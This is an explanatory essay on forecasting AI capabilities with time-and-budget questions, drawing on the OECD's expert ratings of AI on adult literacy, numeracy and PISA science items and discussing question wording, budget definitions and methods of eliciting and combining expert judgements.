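# Forecasting AI capability under fixed development time and budget limits

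## What a time-and-budget question asks

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a date by which machines will do a particular task. Some researchers instead ask experts whether a team could get AI to do the task with a fixed amount of time and money. This is a time-and-budget question, and the caps on time and money are its development limits.

The best-documented examples come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. In 2016 and 2021, it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its test of adult literacy and numeracy. It told them to assume that a research team spent at most one year and USD 1 million preparing a system with current techniques.

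### One chart, three questions

Item 15 of the literacy test in the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* is one of the few that the OECD describes in any detail. It consists of a short newspaper article on a financial topic and two bar charts. Each chart ranks ten countries on one financial indicator, named in its title. The test-taker has to name two countries whose values on one indicator fall within a given range. She can ignore the article, but she has to pick the right chart, find the bars that fall in the range and identify their countries.

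Now suppose that somebody had shown this item to a computer scientist in December 2021, when the OECD was collecting its ratings, and had put three questions to her:

1. Can any existing system answer it as it stands?
2. Could a team make a system that answers it, within one year and for USD 1 million?
3. In what year will AI answer it?

She could reply "no", "yes" and "in five years" without contradicting herself. Her "no" is about what exists now, since she knows of no system that takes in this page and returns two countries. Her "yes" is an engineering judgement. She thinks a team with a year and a million could gather many similar charts and train a system on them. "In five years" is a prediction, and it depends partly on what people choose to work on. She sees nobody with a reason to pay for a system that reads this sort of chart, so she expects AI to acquire the skill as a by-product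 of some larger line of research, around 2026. If she learned tomorrow that a bank badly wanted such a system, she would predict an earlier date, but her second answer would stay the same.

Conversely, another expert might answer "no" to the second question because a million seems far too little, yet expect some laboratory with a hundred times the money to have charts working within eighteen months. So we can't infer an early date from a "yes" or a late date from a "no".

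The OECD's experts split evenly on this item. Nearly all of them agreed that reading charts was still hard for AI. The optimists argued that a team could train a system on enough similar charts and stay within the limits. The OECD reports that the pessimists had in mind a general question-answering system that could handle graphs, images and other formats. They said that no such system existed and that building one would take breakthroughs costing far more than the budget allowed. Both groups were given the same limits of one year and $1 million, but those limits don't specify what kind of system to build, and the two groups pictured different ones.

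In 2016, a survey of machine-learning researchers asked when certain tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could implement them in less than a year if it chose to. A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", and listed this change of wording among the key differences between the two. The wording matters because a task can be feasible for years before any lab does it, and a lab that has done it may not say so. The 2016 question is partly a time-and-budget question, since it sets a time limit and loosely specifies resources, but respondents still answer with a year.

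### Success given the effort

The second question in the list calls for a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another thing holds. Here it is the probability that the system succeeds, given that a team makes the effort. An unconditional forecast, of whether AI will do the task by some date, assumes no effort, so the forecaster must also judge how likely the effort is. The two fit together like this:

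$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{success}\mid\text{effort})\,P(\text{effort}) + P(\text{success}\mid\text{no effort})\,P(\text{no effort})$$

Some invented numbers for the bar chart example show how much the conditional and unconditional forecasts can differ. Suppose the expert gives an 80% chance of success if a team spends the year and the million. She sees a 10% chance that any team will do so in the coming year and, if none does, a 2% chance that AI will manage the task that year anyway, through work aimed at something else. Her unconditional forecast for the year is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 10%. Anyone who read her 80% as the unconditional forecast would overstate the chance of success about eightfold.

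In a time-and-budget question, the word "given" introduces a hypothetical intervention. The OECD's experts had to imagine an effort directed at whatever the test contained, including tasks that no sensible funder would have picked. In practice, funders tend to back projects that look likely to work, so news that somebody had put a million into chart reading would itself be a sign that chart reading was ripe for progress. The experts had no such news, and an expert who assumes that only promising projects get money will answer too high.

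In the 2021 round, the OECD asked the same eleven people both kinds of question. They rated whether current techniques could answer each test item within the development limits, then predicted whether AI would be able to answer it in 2026. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* reports that, by majority vote, AI could already answer 80% of the literacy questions and would be able to answer all of them by 2026.

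### Why set limits at all

Nobody had built a system for the OECD's test questions, and the OECD saw no reason to expect one. Developers would first have to adapt existing techniques, for example by training a system on relevant examples or coding in information about vocabulary or how charts and tables work. Experts therefore had to imagine some amount of preparatory work before they could rate anything. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* explains that limits were set because experts "needed boundaries on the size of the hypothetical development effort". The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) adds that experts should all use the same parameters so that their ratings are consistent.

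If the question doesn't fix a development time and budget, experts may assume different ones. One might picture a graduate student with a month to spare, and another a corporate laboratory working for five years. If the first then rates the bar chart "no" and the second rates it "yes", the tally shows a disagreement about AI even though the two may agree about it entirely.

Allowing no development effort would also give everyone a common boundary, but a poor one. Most tasks would fail because no developer had ever had a reason to try them, so the result would measure demand for the tasks more than the power of the techniques. If effort were unlimited, experts could say "yes" to almost anything that seems possible in principle, and readers would learn little about what is achievable soon.

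The limits of one year and one million came from the 2016 pilot study, whose participants agreed on their own ground rules before rating anything. Stuart Elliott, who ran the pilot for the OECD, describes the permitted effort as a year's work by several people in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He likens it to what a large company might spend to automate a set of literacy tasks that its workers perform often. By this comparison, a "yes" means that an employer could plausibly afford to automate the task. The OECD calls the criteria rough, and by 2021 many of the experts thought the budget was too small.

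### The tests behind the questions

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills is usually called PIAAC, after the programme it belongs to, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. Its first cycle, from 2011 to 2018, covered about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies. The survey has 57 literacy questions about texts such as job postings, web pages and e-mails, and 56 numeracy questions on matters like budgets and travel expenses. In one numeracy question, test-takers use a salesperson's mileage log to work out what her employer owes her for the last trip, given a rate per mile plus a fixed daily amount.

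PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale, which the OECD divides into six levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5. A person in the middle of a level gets about two-thirds of that level's questions right. In literacy, an adult at the middle of Level 2 correctly answers 92% of Level 1 questions but 26% of Level 3 questions. A Level 3 adult correctly answers over 90% of Level 2 questions and fewer than 30% of Level 4 questions. The table combines the number of questions at each difficulty with adults' scores on the whole test, which come from the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*.

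| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at Level 1 and below | 7 | 9 |
| Questions at Level 2 | 15 | 21 |
| Questions at Level 3 | 23 | 20 |
| Questions at Level 4 and above | 12 | 6 |
| Whole-test score, Level 2 adult | 41% | 52% |
| Whole-test score, average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Whole-test score, Level 3 adult | 67% | 74% |
| Whole-test score, Level 4 adult | 86% | 90% |

Across the participating OECD countries, 54% of adults score below Level 3 in literacy and only 10% score above it. Issues in Science and Technology gives an example question from Level 3 and another from Level 4. The Level 3 question shows a web page about international telephone calls and asks when a caller needs a particular calling code. The Level 4 question shows search results for books on genetically modified food and asks which book finds fault with the arguments on both sides. In 2016 a program could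 get close to the first answer by searching the page for the code, but no keyword in the second question would lead it to the right book.

The human difficulty levels apply only loosely to machines. In one numeracy item, the test-taker counts packaged bottles in a picture, which most adults find trivial. The experts gave AI their lowest rating on this item because the packaging hid many of the bottles from an image-recognition system, not because the arithmetic was hard.

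The OECD's other test, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), measures what 15-year-olds know and can do in reading, mathematics and science. For its work on AI, the OECD used 20 published PISA science questions, most of them in text.

### From 2009 to the OECD rounds

All of these studies rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining specialists' judgements and combining them into something a decision-maker can use. People use it when direct evidence is thin. AI had plenty of direct evidence in 2016 from benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare systems. But Baret, Révai and colleagues, who set out the OECD's methods, found that this evidence was scattered, highly technical, mostly about narrow tasks and not readily comparable to human skills. They also remark that theirs is "not primarily a forecasting task", because what current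 technology can do ought to be knowable. This is true of the techniques, but less obviously true of a year-long project that nobody has run, because an expert can only predict its outcome.

Researchers asked about funding in AI forecasts before the OECD did. In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like competence (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). They asked when AI would reach four milestones and how funding of USD 100 billion a year would change the timing. The funding was a condition on the forecast date, and the questions did not specify a particular system to build.

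The OECD pilot followed in May 2016, when 11 computer scientists met for two days and rated PIAAC's literacy, numeracy and computer problem-solving questions. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Comparing the Skill Levels of Computers with the Skills Possessed By Adults* records a grant of USD 26,740 for the pilot. AI Impacts, a research group that studies expert opinion on AI, ran its first survey the same year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers. AI Impacts ran further surveys in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), kept the one-year definition of "feasible".

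The OECD returned to PIAAC in December 2021 with 11 experts, six of them from the pilot. They disagreed so sharply about numeracy that in September 2022 the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate that part again under revised instructions. The OECD also had the PISA science questions rated in 2022, first by 12 of the established experts and then by 33 new ones.

### What governments want the answers for

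The OECD's work on AI and skills is based in its education research centre and is part of a wider programme that Germany's labour ministry supports. It is intended for people who plan schooling and employment policy. According to the OECD's *Setting the stage*, they need to know which work tasks employers may automate, which skills may lose their value and what today's students should learn instead.

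*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) focused on techniques that researchers had demonstrated but employers had not yet widely applied, since wide adoption of a new technology often takes a decade or more. Schools also change slowly, so a list of existing products would warn them too late. Elliott estimated from the pilot that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the PIAAC skills daily at a proficiency that computers were close to matching, while 13% used them daily at a higher proficiency. The remaining quarter did not use them every day. The usual advice would be more education, but Elliott doubts that it can work here, because no country's schools bring the vast majority of adults above the level that computers were close to matching.

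The experts' ratings alone cannot show that jobs will change, because a time-and-budget question deliberately leaves out whether anybody will make the effort to automate the work. That effort is much more likely at work than in the exam room, since no company earns anything by automating a literacy test, while plenty would save wages by automating the paperwork that the test imitates. But the skill may not carry over, and a system trained on PIAAC-style charts with a million-dollar budget may fail on the charts in a real office. Cost, regulation and public acceptance also affect whether jobs change. The OECD has kept this distinction between capability and job change in later work that compares AI's capabilities with the requirements of occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the organisation presents the result as a measure of potential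 exposure to current AI, not as a prediction of job losses.

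## Writing the question: the task, the system, the permitted techniques and the limits

The OECD's experts disagreed about the bar charts even though the OECD had given them written instructions. Baret and colleagues reprint the instructions for the 2021 round, which kept the limits that experts had agreed on in 2016. The OECD told the experts to consider "current" computer techniques and to allow for "reasonable advance preparation". It asked them to imagine a development team with "detailed information about the types of questions included in the test", one year and USD 1 million "to build and refine a system to work with such questions". They also had to imagine two separate systems, one for all the literacy items and one for all the numeracy items.

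The writer of a time-and-budget question has to pick a task, say which techniques the team may use, set the size of the effort and describe the system it should produce. The OECD had trouble with all four, especially describing the system.

### The task

An expert asked whether AI can do arithmetic has to decide for herself what counts as arithmetic. If she is shown item 20 of the numeracy test, which uses a salesperson's mileage log, she can see what the system has to do. For an invented one-day trip of 180 miles, at USD 0.50 a mile and USD 40 a day, the employer owes 180 × 0.50 + 40 = USD 130. Any computer can do that sum, so the experts argued about whether a system could work with the log's table.

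A concrete item can also mislead, because people who write tests for humans take some abilities for granted, such as short-term memory and object recognition. In the 2016 pilot, the experts gave the item with the packaged bottles their lowest rating because AI could not recognise many of the bottles. The OECD wanted to know about numeracy, so the rating was close to useless for its purpose, although an employer who wanted bottles counted would rightly call the result a failure.

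Some experts proposed first listing the abilities that an item requires and then rating AI on each one. The OECD decided against this because the experts would have had to agree on a list of abilities and on which ones each item required. Instead, it added an open question asking which parts of a task AI could do if it could not do the whole task. Only a few experts used it, and the OECD dropped it from later rounds.

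The answer format caused a smaller problem of the same kind. Some PIAAC items require the test-taker to click on an option, others to type a reply or highlight a passage. According to the OECD, the experts thought computers might have considerable difficulty with some of these actions, including clicking. If an expert answers "no" because of the clicking, the answer gives no information about the computer's literacy.

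The OECD also didn't specify how reliable a system has to be on a single item, so each expert has to set her own pass mark. An expert who believes that a system would get four out of five mileage logs right could reasonably answer that AI can do item 20, that it probably can, or that it can't yet do it properly.

### The permitted techniques

The OECD defined current techniques as available techniques covered well enough in the research literature that "we can describe their capabilities and limitations". A team may therefore use a method that no company has turned into a product. Elliott (2018) writes that the pilot's experts likewise judged what techniques had shown in research settings and left out any that might arrive later.

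Adapting a technique is hard to distinguish from inventing one, because nearly every year-long project involves some invention. If the team finds a better way to feed tables into a language model, one expert will call it engineering and another research. The OECD tried to clarify the distinction for the PISA science questions in 2022. In the wording that Baret and colleagues reprint, the imagined system should involve "the application of existing AI techniques, not research to develop new approaches". This makes the intention clearer, but each expert must still judge the borderline cases.

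Multimodal systems, which process text, images and other formats together, were a borderline case. Some experts who gave low numeracy ratings favoured this approach. Researchers had already published work on it, so the team could have used it. But the experts considered it immature, and the team could not assume that other researchers would improve it in time, at least on the natural reading of "current". The OECD did not specify whether a method published during the development year would count, and this later divided the specialists who rated numeracy in 2022.

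### The effort

The effort consists of a team, a period and a sum of money. Elliott describes a year's work by several people, which is an amount of labour, while the year in the 2021 instructions is calendar time. The two are nearly equivalent for a small project, but they differ if an expert imagines thirty people doing the work in two months, or a method that needs little labour but many months of computing.

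What the team knows about the test matters more. A team that had all 56 numeracy items could store the answers and get a perfect score for almost no money. The OECD avoided this by giving the team information about the types of questions and asking for a system that works with "such questions", so the system has to handle items its developers have not seen. But the instructions don't specify how much the new items may differ from the known ones. An expert could have in mind a log with only the numbers changed, or a much harder one with two rates, a currency conversion and a coffee stain.

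### One system, but how general?

A narrow system handles one type of question, while a general system handles a whole domain, including new questions. The OECD asked for one system per domain to rule out a separate program for each item. It reports that some experts instead treated each type of question as a separate problem and asked whether AI could solve it. Computer scientists often work this way, with a narrowly defined problem and a set of training examples.

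The experts split along these lines over the mileage log item. Some rated it high, arguing that a team could fine-tune a general question-answering system (train it further on examples of the task) until it could handle tables of this sort. Others accepted that fine-tuning might well solve this one item but rated it low, because the same system also had to solve every other numeracy item, and combining all the solutions would take much more work.

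The experts had a milder version of the same dispute over literacy. Some thought certain items needed only "shallow" processing, which matches patterns, for example by returning the passage whose wording is most like the question. Others considered the entire test and similar tasks outside it, and concluded that the system would have to interpret what the text means. The experts disagreed more about the numeracy items because these are more varied, with more graphs, images, tables and maps.

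Even an expert who obeyed the instruction could imagine very different things. The OECD records three designs that the group discussed for numeracy:

- One of the optimists proposed a set of dedicated systems, each trained on a huge number of examples of one question type. A classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, would read each item and pass it to the right system.
- An expert from the middle of the range proposed building separate components for language understanding, analogical reasoning, image processing and problem solving, and combining them.
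- Some of the experts with lower ratings proposed the multimodal system, trained on many kinds of task at once so that it would reason more generally.

The classifier design meets the instruction as worded, because it is one system and takes every item in the test. But the experts called it narrow and "brittle", since small changes to the tasks could defeat it. Asking for one system therefore does not ensure a general one. To ensure generality, the question must also specify something about the test items.

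An expert's ratings can depend heavily on how general a system the expert assumes. Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing at the University of Memphis, was one of the six experts who took part in both the 2016 and 2021 assessments. His average rating for AI's numeracy fell from 70% to 2% because in 2021 he assumed a much more general system. The OECD reports that he gave the same reason for lowering his literacy ratings, where he had in mind a system as flexible as a human reader.

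| Expert | Average numeracy rating, 2016 | Average numeracy rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

The mean of these six averages rises from 58% to 67%. Without Rus, the mean of the other five rises from 56% to 80%, so his change of interpretation removes about two-thirds of the apparent progress. His interpretation was reasonable, because the OECD had asked for a single system that could do everything in the domain. The other five may also have changed which system they had in mind over the five years, but only Rus explained a drop.

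Discussion showed that the experts agreed on a good deal. Both camps seemed to accept that a collection of narrow solutions could solve the numeracy test and that a system with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. They also agreed that narrow systems built for the literacy items would have no practical use outside PIAAC. This counts against the narrow reading, since governments care about the test only because it resembles work. But requiring a system as flexible as a person would be too strict, because many useful office programs would fail. A sensible requirement lies between the two, and the OECD moved towards it in the next version of its instructions.

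### The revisions of 2022

The OECD revised the instructions before it brought in the four specialists in mathematical reasoning in September 2022. It also used the revised approach for the PISA science questions.

| | 2021 instructions | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effort | USD 1 million over one year | An effort the size of a major commercial AI development project, in place of the USD 1 million |
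| Form of the answer | No allowance for changing it | Experts may imagine changes of format that remove trivial obstacles but leave the tested ability alone |
| Account of the domain | The test items | A summary of the skills and question types, plus nine example items of low, medium and high difficulty |
| The system | One per domain, which the expert need not describe | The expert describes one system for the whole domain, then rates that system on each item |

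Having experts describe the system first was probably the best of these changes. The idea came out of the 2021 discussion, where talking about particular designs had helped people understand each other. It also allowed the rating question to be reworded. In 2021 the OECD had asked about "AI technology" in general. Baret and colleagues report that experts at its methodology meeting favoured "How confident are you that your AI system could carry out this task?" Because the question says "your", an expert who has described a classifier with twelve programs behind it can't quietly switch to a human-like reasoner halfway through the test. Two experts may still describe different systems, but the organisers can now see when they do.

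The nine examples are meant to show experts how broad the domain is. Baret and colleagues compare them to a representative set of training data, from which an expert can infer what else the system might be given. More examples would have helped, but PIAAC has a limited number of items, and experts who already have dozens of items to rate will only do so much preparatory reading.

The OECD made the effort more realistic by replacing the million-dollar limit with a "major commercial" project. Whatever the merits of a larger budget, this wording is harder to defend, because it gives up some of the precision that was the reason for having a limit. The cost of a major commercial AI project differs enormously from one company to another, and an expert at a university may have little idea of it.

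The specialists found the new exercise clear and had no trouble with the idea of a single system. Their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly high, this time because they treated the development period differently from one another.

In mid-2022 the OECD had already gone further, setting no cap on time or money for a set of occupational tasks. Kalamova, in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, counts 13 of these tasks, from six occupations. The experts could assume "any level of development effort" as long as the work used established techniques. That requirement was the only limit left, and the numeracy rounds show that experts can disagree about what it covers.

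### What the money has to cover

Even an exact sum leaves a lot open. The OECD gave its imaginary team USD 1 million and did not break the figure down.

The question first needs to specify whether the budget covers salaries. If an engineer costs an employer, say, USD 200,000 a year with overheads, five engineers use up a budget of USD 1 million in a year and leave nothing for computing. An expert at a university, where the staff are already on the payroll, may assume the whole million is for machines and data. She and a colleague from industry who counts salaries would then be rating projects of quite different sizes.

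The question should state whose computing prices apply, because a large laboratory with its own data centre may pay much less per hour than a small firm that rents computing time. It should also make clear that failed experiments count towards the budget, since the team will run many of them.

Data can matter more than either. The optimists of 2021 relied on having enough charts or tables to train on. Suppose the classifier design needs 12 dedicated systems, each with 10,000 labelled examples at USD 2 apiece. Labelling alone costs USD 240,000, almost a quarter of the budget. Some data, such as medical records or a company's internal accounts, are not for sale. If the question doesn't specify whether the team has access to them, an expert may answer "no" because of privacy law and appear pessimistic about AI.

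Whether the team may use an existing trained model can decide the answer by itself. According to the OECD, the experts often had GPT-3 in mind, a large language model from the company OpenAI. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, and other teams then adapt it to particular tasks. The phrase "current techniques" does not make clear whether the team gets the trained model or only the published method for training one. If it has the model, it can spend the year and the million on adaptation effort, which means fitting the model to the task by further training, prompting or adding tools. If it has only the method, the money may run out before it has a model to adapt. Most experts would surely assume that the team has the model, but the question can state this in one sentence.

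All of this is development cost, which the team pays once, before the system goes into use. Running cost is what the owner pays each time the system does the task, mainly for computing or the model supplier's fees. The OECD's million was for building and refining a system, and the instructions set no limit on the cost of each answer. The OECD treats the technology's cost as a matter of adoption, not capability, which is consistent but weakens the comparison with a large company automating its paperwork.

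Take a company that handles $n$ expense claims a year. A clerk costs $h$ per claim, the system costs $c$ per claim to run, and development cost $D$. As long as $c$ is smaller than $h$, the company recovers its investment after

$$T = \frac{D}{n\,(h-c)}$$

years. With 200,000 claims a year, a clerk at USD 5 per claim, a running cost of USD 1 and a development cost of USD 1 million, $T$ is 1.25 years, or 15 months. With a running cost of USD 6 the company never gets its money back, however cheap the system was to build.

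Running cost also affects whether the system can do the task. A developer can have a model attempt each problem a thousand times and keep the most common answer, which is often more accurate than a single attempt. If the question sets no limit on running cost, an expert may answer "yes" because they imagine a system that spends USD 500 to calculate a USD 130 mileage payment.

### A model question for December 2026

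The following question starts from the mileage log and turns it into a piece of office work. The companies, thresholds and sums are invented.

> An employee returns from a business trip and submits an expense claim consisting of a mileage log, photographs of receipts and a short note. The system receives the claim and the company's written travel policy, and must return the amount that the company owes, leaving out any expense that the policy forbids. An examiner tries the system on 1,000 claims from 20 companies. The developers have seen neither these claims nor these companies' policies. Three auditors have agreed on the right amount for each claim. The system passes if it gets at least as many amounts right as experienced clerks get, on average, when they process the same claims. The twelve attached examples range from the simplest claims to the hardest. One system must handle all the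 claims, but it may combine several models and programs, and it may receive the documents in any convenient file format. Nobody corrects its answers or adjusts it to a particular company. The team may use only methods that researchers had published by 1 December 2026 and whose strengths and limits they could describe, and only AI models that the public could download or pay to use on that date. The team works from 1 January to 31 December 2027 and spends at most USD 1 million, at 2026 market prices. The budget covers salaries and overheads, computing, fees for existing models, labelling of data and failed attempts, but not the original training of existing models. Other companies supply 50,000 past claims free of charge. In use, the system may cost at most USD 1 per claim in computing and fees, which is separate from the development budget. In a few sentences, what system would you have the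 team build? If a team makes this effort, what is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your system passes? Do you know of an existing system that would pass with no further work, and if so, which one?

The task is to settle a whole claim because an employer could use a system that does this, but nobody needs one that only answers item 20. The photographs require image recognition, as the bottles did, but here it is part of the job, so a system that can't read a crumpled receipt should fail. Allowing any file format removes obstacles, such as clicking, that have nothing to do with the work.

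The 20 unfamiliar companies determine how general the system has to be. It must work for more than one firm's forms, but it can pass even if it handles only travel expenses. The question therefore doesn't need to forbid the classifier design, since a dozen narrow programs are general enough for this purpose if they can handle companies their developers never saw. The attached examples give every expert the same idea of how messy a claim can be.

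Comparing the system with clerks sets a pass mark without the writer having to guess what accuracy is good enough, since employers already accept their clerks' errors. Testing many claims reduces the effect of luck. If a system is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its score on $N$ claims has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / N}$. That is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 claims, against 2.9 points for a test of 56 items. The true standard error would be somewhat higher, because a system that misreads one company's policy will get many of that company's claims wrong together. This is one reason to use 20 companies instead of two. Corrections are banned because a system with a clerk fixing its errors could pass thanks to the clerk's ability.

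The cut-off date for methods and models is the most debatable clause. It limits the question to techniques that experts can already assess and stops them from counting on a better model in the summer of 2027, although a real team would switch to one. Deleting the clause would suit someone who wants to know what companies will have by the end of 2027, but the answers would then combine judgements about how good the team is likely to be and how fast the rest of the field will move.

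The budget uses market prices so that an expert at a large laboratory doesn't apply her employer's internal prices. It excludes the cost of originally training existing models because such a team would pay to use a model or download one rather than train its own from scratch. The team gets past claims for free because the question is about AI, and the answer could otherwise depend on confidentiality. The question sets no team size because a fixed number of people might not fit the budget. The cap of USD 1 per claim still saves money for a company that pays clerks USD 5 per claim, and it rules out brute force.

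The expert describes her system before she gives a number, for the reason that emerged in 2021. Her probability assumes that the effort takes place, so she doesn't have to guess whether anyone will fund it. She is also asked to name an existing system because circumstances have changed since the OECD's rounds, when nobody had reason to expect one that could take the test. In 2026 an expert may well know of a general model that can settle these claims without adaptation. If so, the organisers should test it on the 1,000 claims.

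## Collecting and combining the experts' ratings

After choosing a question, the organisers must decide which experts to ask, whether the experts may confer, and how to combine a dozen answers into one figure. The OECD tried several ways of doing this between 2016 and 2022. The choice of method made little difference to the literacy results, but the numeracy results depended heavily on who was in the group and how the OECD counted their votes.

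### From a meeting to a survey

The OECD found the 11 computer scientists for its 2016 pilot through recommendations from social scientists who study AI and the economy and from other computer scientists. The experts received the test questions in advance, met for two days and gave their ratings at the meeting. Baret and colleagues think the long discussion was necessary because the group still had to work out what it was rating. But the travel was expensive, and the experts had little time to reflect alone. They also had too little time for technical detail, so an expert who knew of a relevant technique could only mention a research article before the group moved on.

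In 2021 the OECD switched to a modified Delphi method. In a standard Delphi, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator then sends them a summary of the group's answers and they answer again, repeating this until they agree. Anonymity should protect them from dominant colleagues and the urge to conform, while the feedback lets them learn from each other.

In 2021, the 11 experts had a week to read the 113 literacy and numeracy questions and then two weeks to rate them online. Ten days later they met online for four hours. Each expert had a handout showing their own rating of each question next to the group average, and they focused on the questions they disagreed about most. Unlike in a standard Delphi, the experts could also write to each other while they were still rating. The OECD allowed this because one expert might know of a system that the others had not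 heard of.

After the meeting, the experts could change their ratings in the survey, but none of the 11 did. Baret and colleagues suggest the meeting had made a second round seem unnecessary, since experts often told the group how they would change a rating. The experts had also spent a long time on the 113 questions. The OECD dropped the option from its later studies.

The published ratings for 2021 are therefore the ones the experts gave before they talked. These ratings still contain any misunderstandings that were cleared up later, and the corrected judgements appear only in the OECD's account of the discussion. In practice, the study was a single survey followed by a long group interview about it.

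The four specialists who rated numeracy again in 2022 also did a survey and then met online. The OECD chose them for their publications and conference work.

### What discussion does to an estimate

Experts do revise their ratings when the organisers make it easy. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help, assuming that a particular hacking puzzle was the hardest one the model could solve. Like forecasts under fixed time and budget limits, this is a conditional probability about AI, and experts find it hard for similar reasons.

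The researchers used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of Delphi. For each of five puzzles, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in their group and two and a half minutes to give a final figure. They reconsidered one estimate at a time, while the arguments were still fresh. On the first puzzle, six of the seven experts whose estimates the paper lists changed their figure, one from 75% to 30%.

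The experts worked in two separate groups, and discussion brought the ratings closer together within each group but further apart between them. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one group initially gave 40%, 55% and 60%, and two in the other gave 32% and 35%. After discussion, the first three gave 55%, 60% and 60%, and the other two both gave 33%. The gap between the group averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. One group had concluded that a model able to solve the puzzle would greatly help criminals with modest technical skills. The other had decided that real malware work is too messy for success at puzzles to indicate much about it.

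Five people are too few to establish a general rule, but the example should worry anyone who relies on one small panel. If the researchers had run only one of these groups, they would have seen close agreement and had no reason to suspect that similar experts in another online group had settled on a very different number. Baret and colleagues list group polarisation, overconfidence and groupthink among the known risks of letting experts talk to each other.

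Discussion also helps organisers find out when an expert has misread the question, which is hard to do any other way. Murray and colleagues discarded two experts' answers after confirming, in conversations following the workshop, that they had misunderstood the question. In a survey without discussion, those answers would have been included in the average. Discussion also lets people who know little about a topic defer to those who know more. Organisers can instead try to give more weight to experts who score well on test questions with known answers, but valid weights are hard to obtain and experts may resent being marked. The OECD gave every expert the same weight.

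### Recruiting a silent crowd

The alternative is to ask many people who never meet and to average their answers. Random errors then tend to cancel. If each expert's error has standard deviation σ (a measure of its typical size) and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the average of $n$ experts has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the experts' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and going from 12 experts to 33 reduces the typical error of the average by about 40%. If ρ is 0.3, the reduction is only about 5%, because averaging doesn't remove the error the experts share. Some correlation is likely, since computer scientists read the same papers and can misread an instruction in the same way.

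The OECD tried using a larger group to rate its PISA science questions. The 12 established experts completed a survey and then met online, while the new recruits had a month to complete the survey and had no contact with each other. Baret and colleagues report how many people the OECD had to approach.

| | Recommended by established experts | Found by the OECD | Graduate students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
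| Contacted | 119 | 51 | 19 | 189 |
| Expressed interest | 34 | 10 | 19 | 63 |
| Completed the survey | 13 | 5 | 15 | 33 |

Of the 170 experienced computer scientists, 18 (about 11%) completed the survey, and nearly half of the final group were students. The students seem more willing to take part than they were, because they had responded to a form that the OECD circulated through university forums and its established experts, and nobody knows how many others ignored it.

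Each student was to receive EUR 250. For the 44 experienced scientists who had shown interest, the OECD ran a small experiment with four randomly assigned groups of 11. It offered one group EUR 800 each, another co-authorship of a report, a third both, and the fourth nothing. The combined offer worked best. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five offered only co-authorship. Few of those offered nothing finished, although participants said their strongest motive was interest in the assessment and this group was presumably just as interested.

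The OECD asked both groups how confident they were that AI could answer each question, and averaged the replies. Overall confidence was 61%.

| Difficulty of science question | 12 established experts | 33 new participants |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% |
| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% |

The OECD concluded that additional experts "do not add value" and decided to keep working with small groups of people it knew. The decision is hard to dispute on cost, but the figures are weaker evidence for it. In literacy and science, the experts' overall averages had a standard deviation of roughly 16 points, so chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 5 points between groups of 12 and 33. The actual gaps are 5, 9 and 11 points, which could be mostly luck. However, the new participants were less confident at every level of difficulty.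 They also included many more students, so it is impossible to say what caused the difference.

The comparison is even less informative about the effect of discussion, because both columns average answers that people gave individually. The established experts had worked together before and saw the questions in advance, but they too gave their ratings before their meeting. To measure that effect, the OECD would have needed a second set of ratings from the established experts after they had talked.

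Suitable experts are still scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed who else could provide estimates. People with deep knowledge of both AI and the field in question give the most valid answers but are very hard to find. Skilled general forecasters can match specialists on some questions, though nobody knows whether this holds for highly technical ones. The workshop also considered language models playing the part of experts. These are cheap, and their estimates can be coherent and point in a plausible direction, but researchers have yet to show that they are accurate. Asking AI systems to assess AI systems is also somewhat circular. Comparing their estimates with those of a human panel is a limited check because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, human groups have diverged so much on these topics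 that the human baseline is itself uncertain.

### What "Maybe" means

In the 2016 pilot, experts could choose yes, no or "Maybe" when judging whether AI could answer a test question. The discussion showed that some experts used "Maybe" when they did not know, while others used it when they thought AI would probably succeed.

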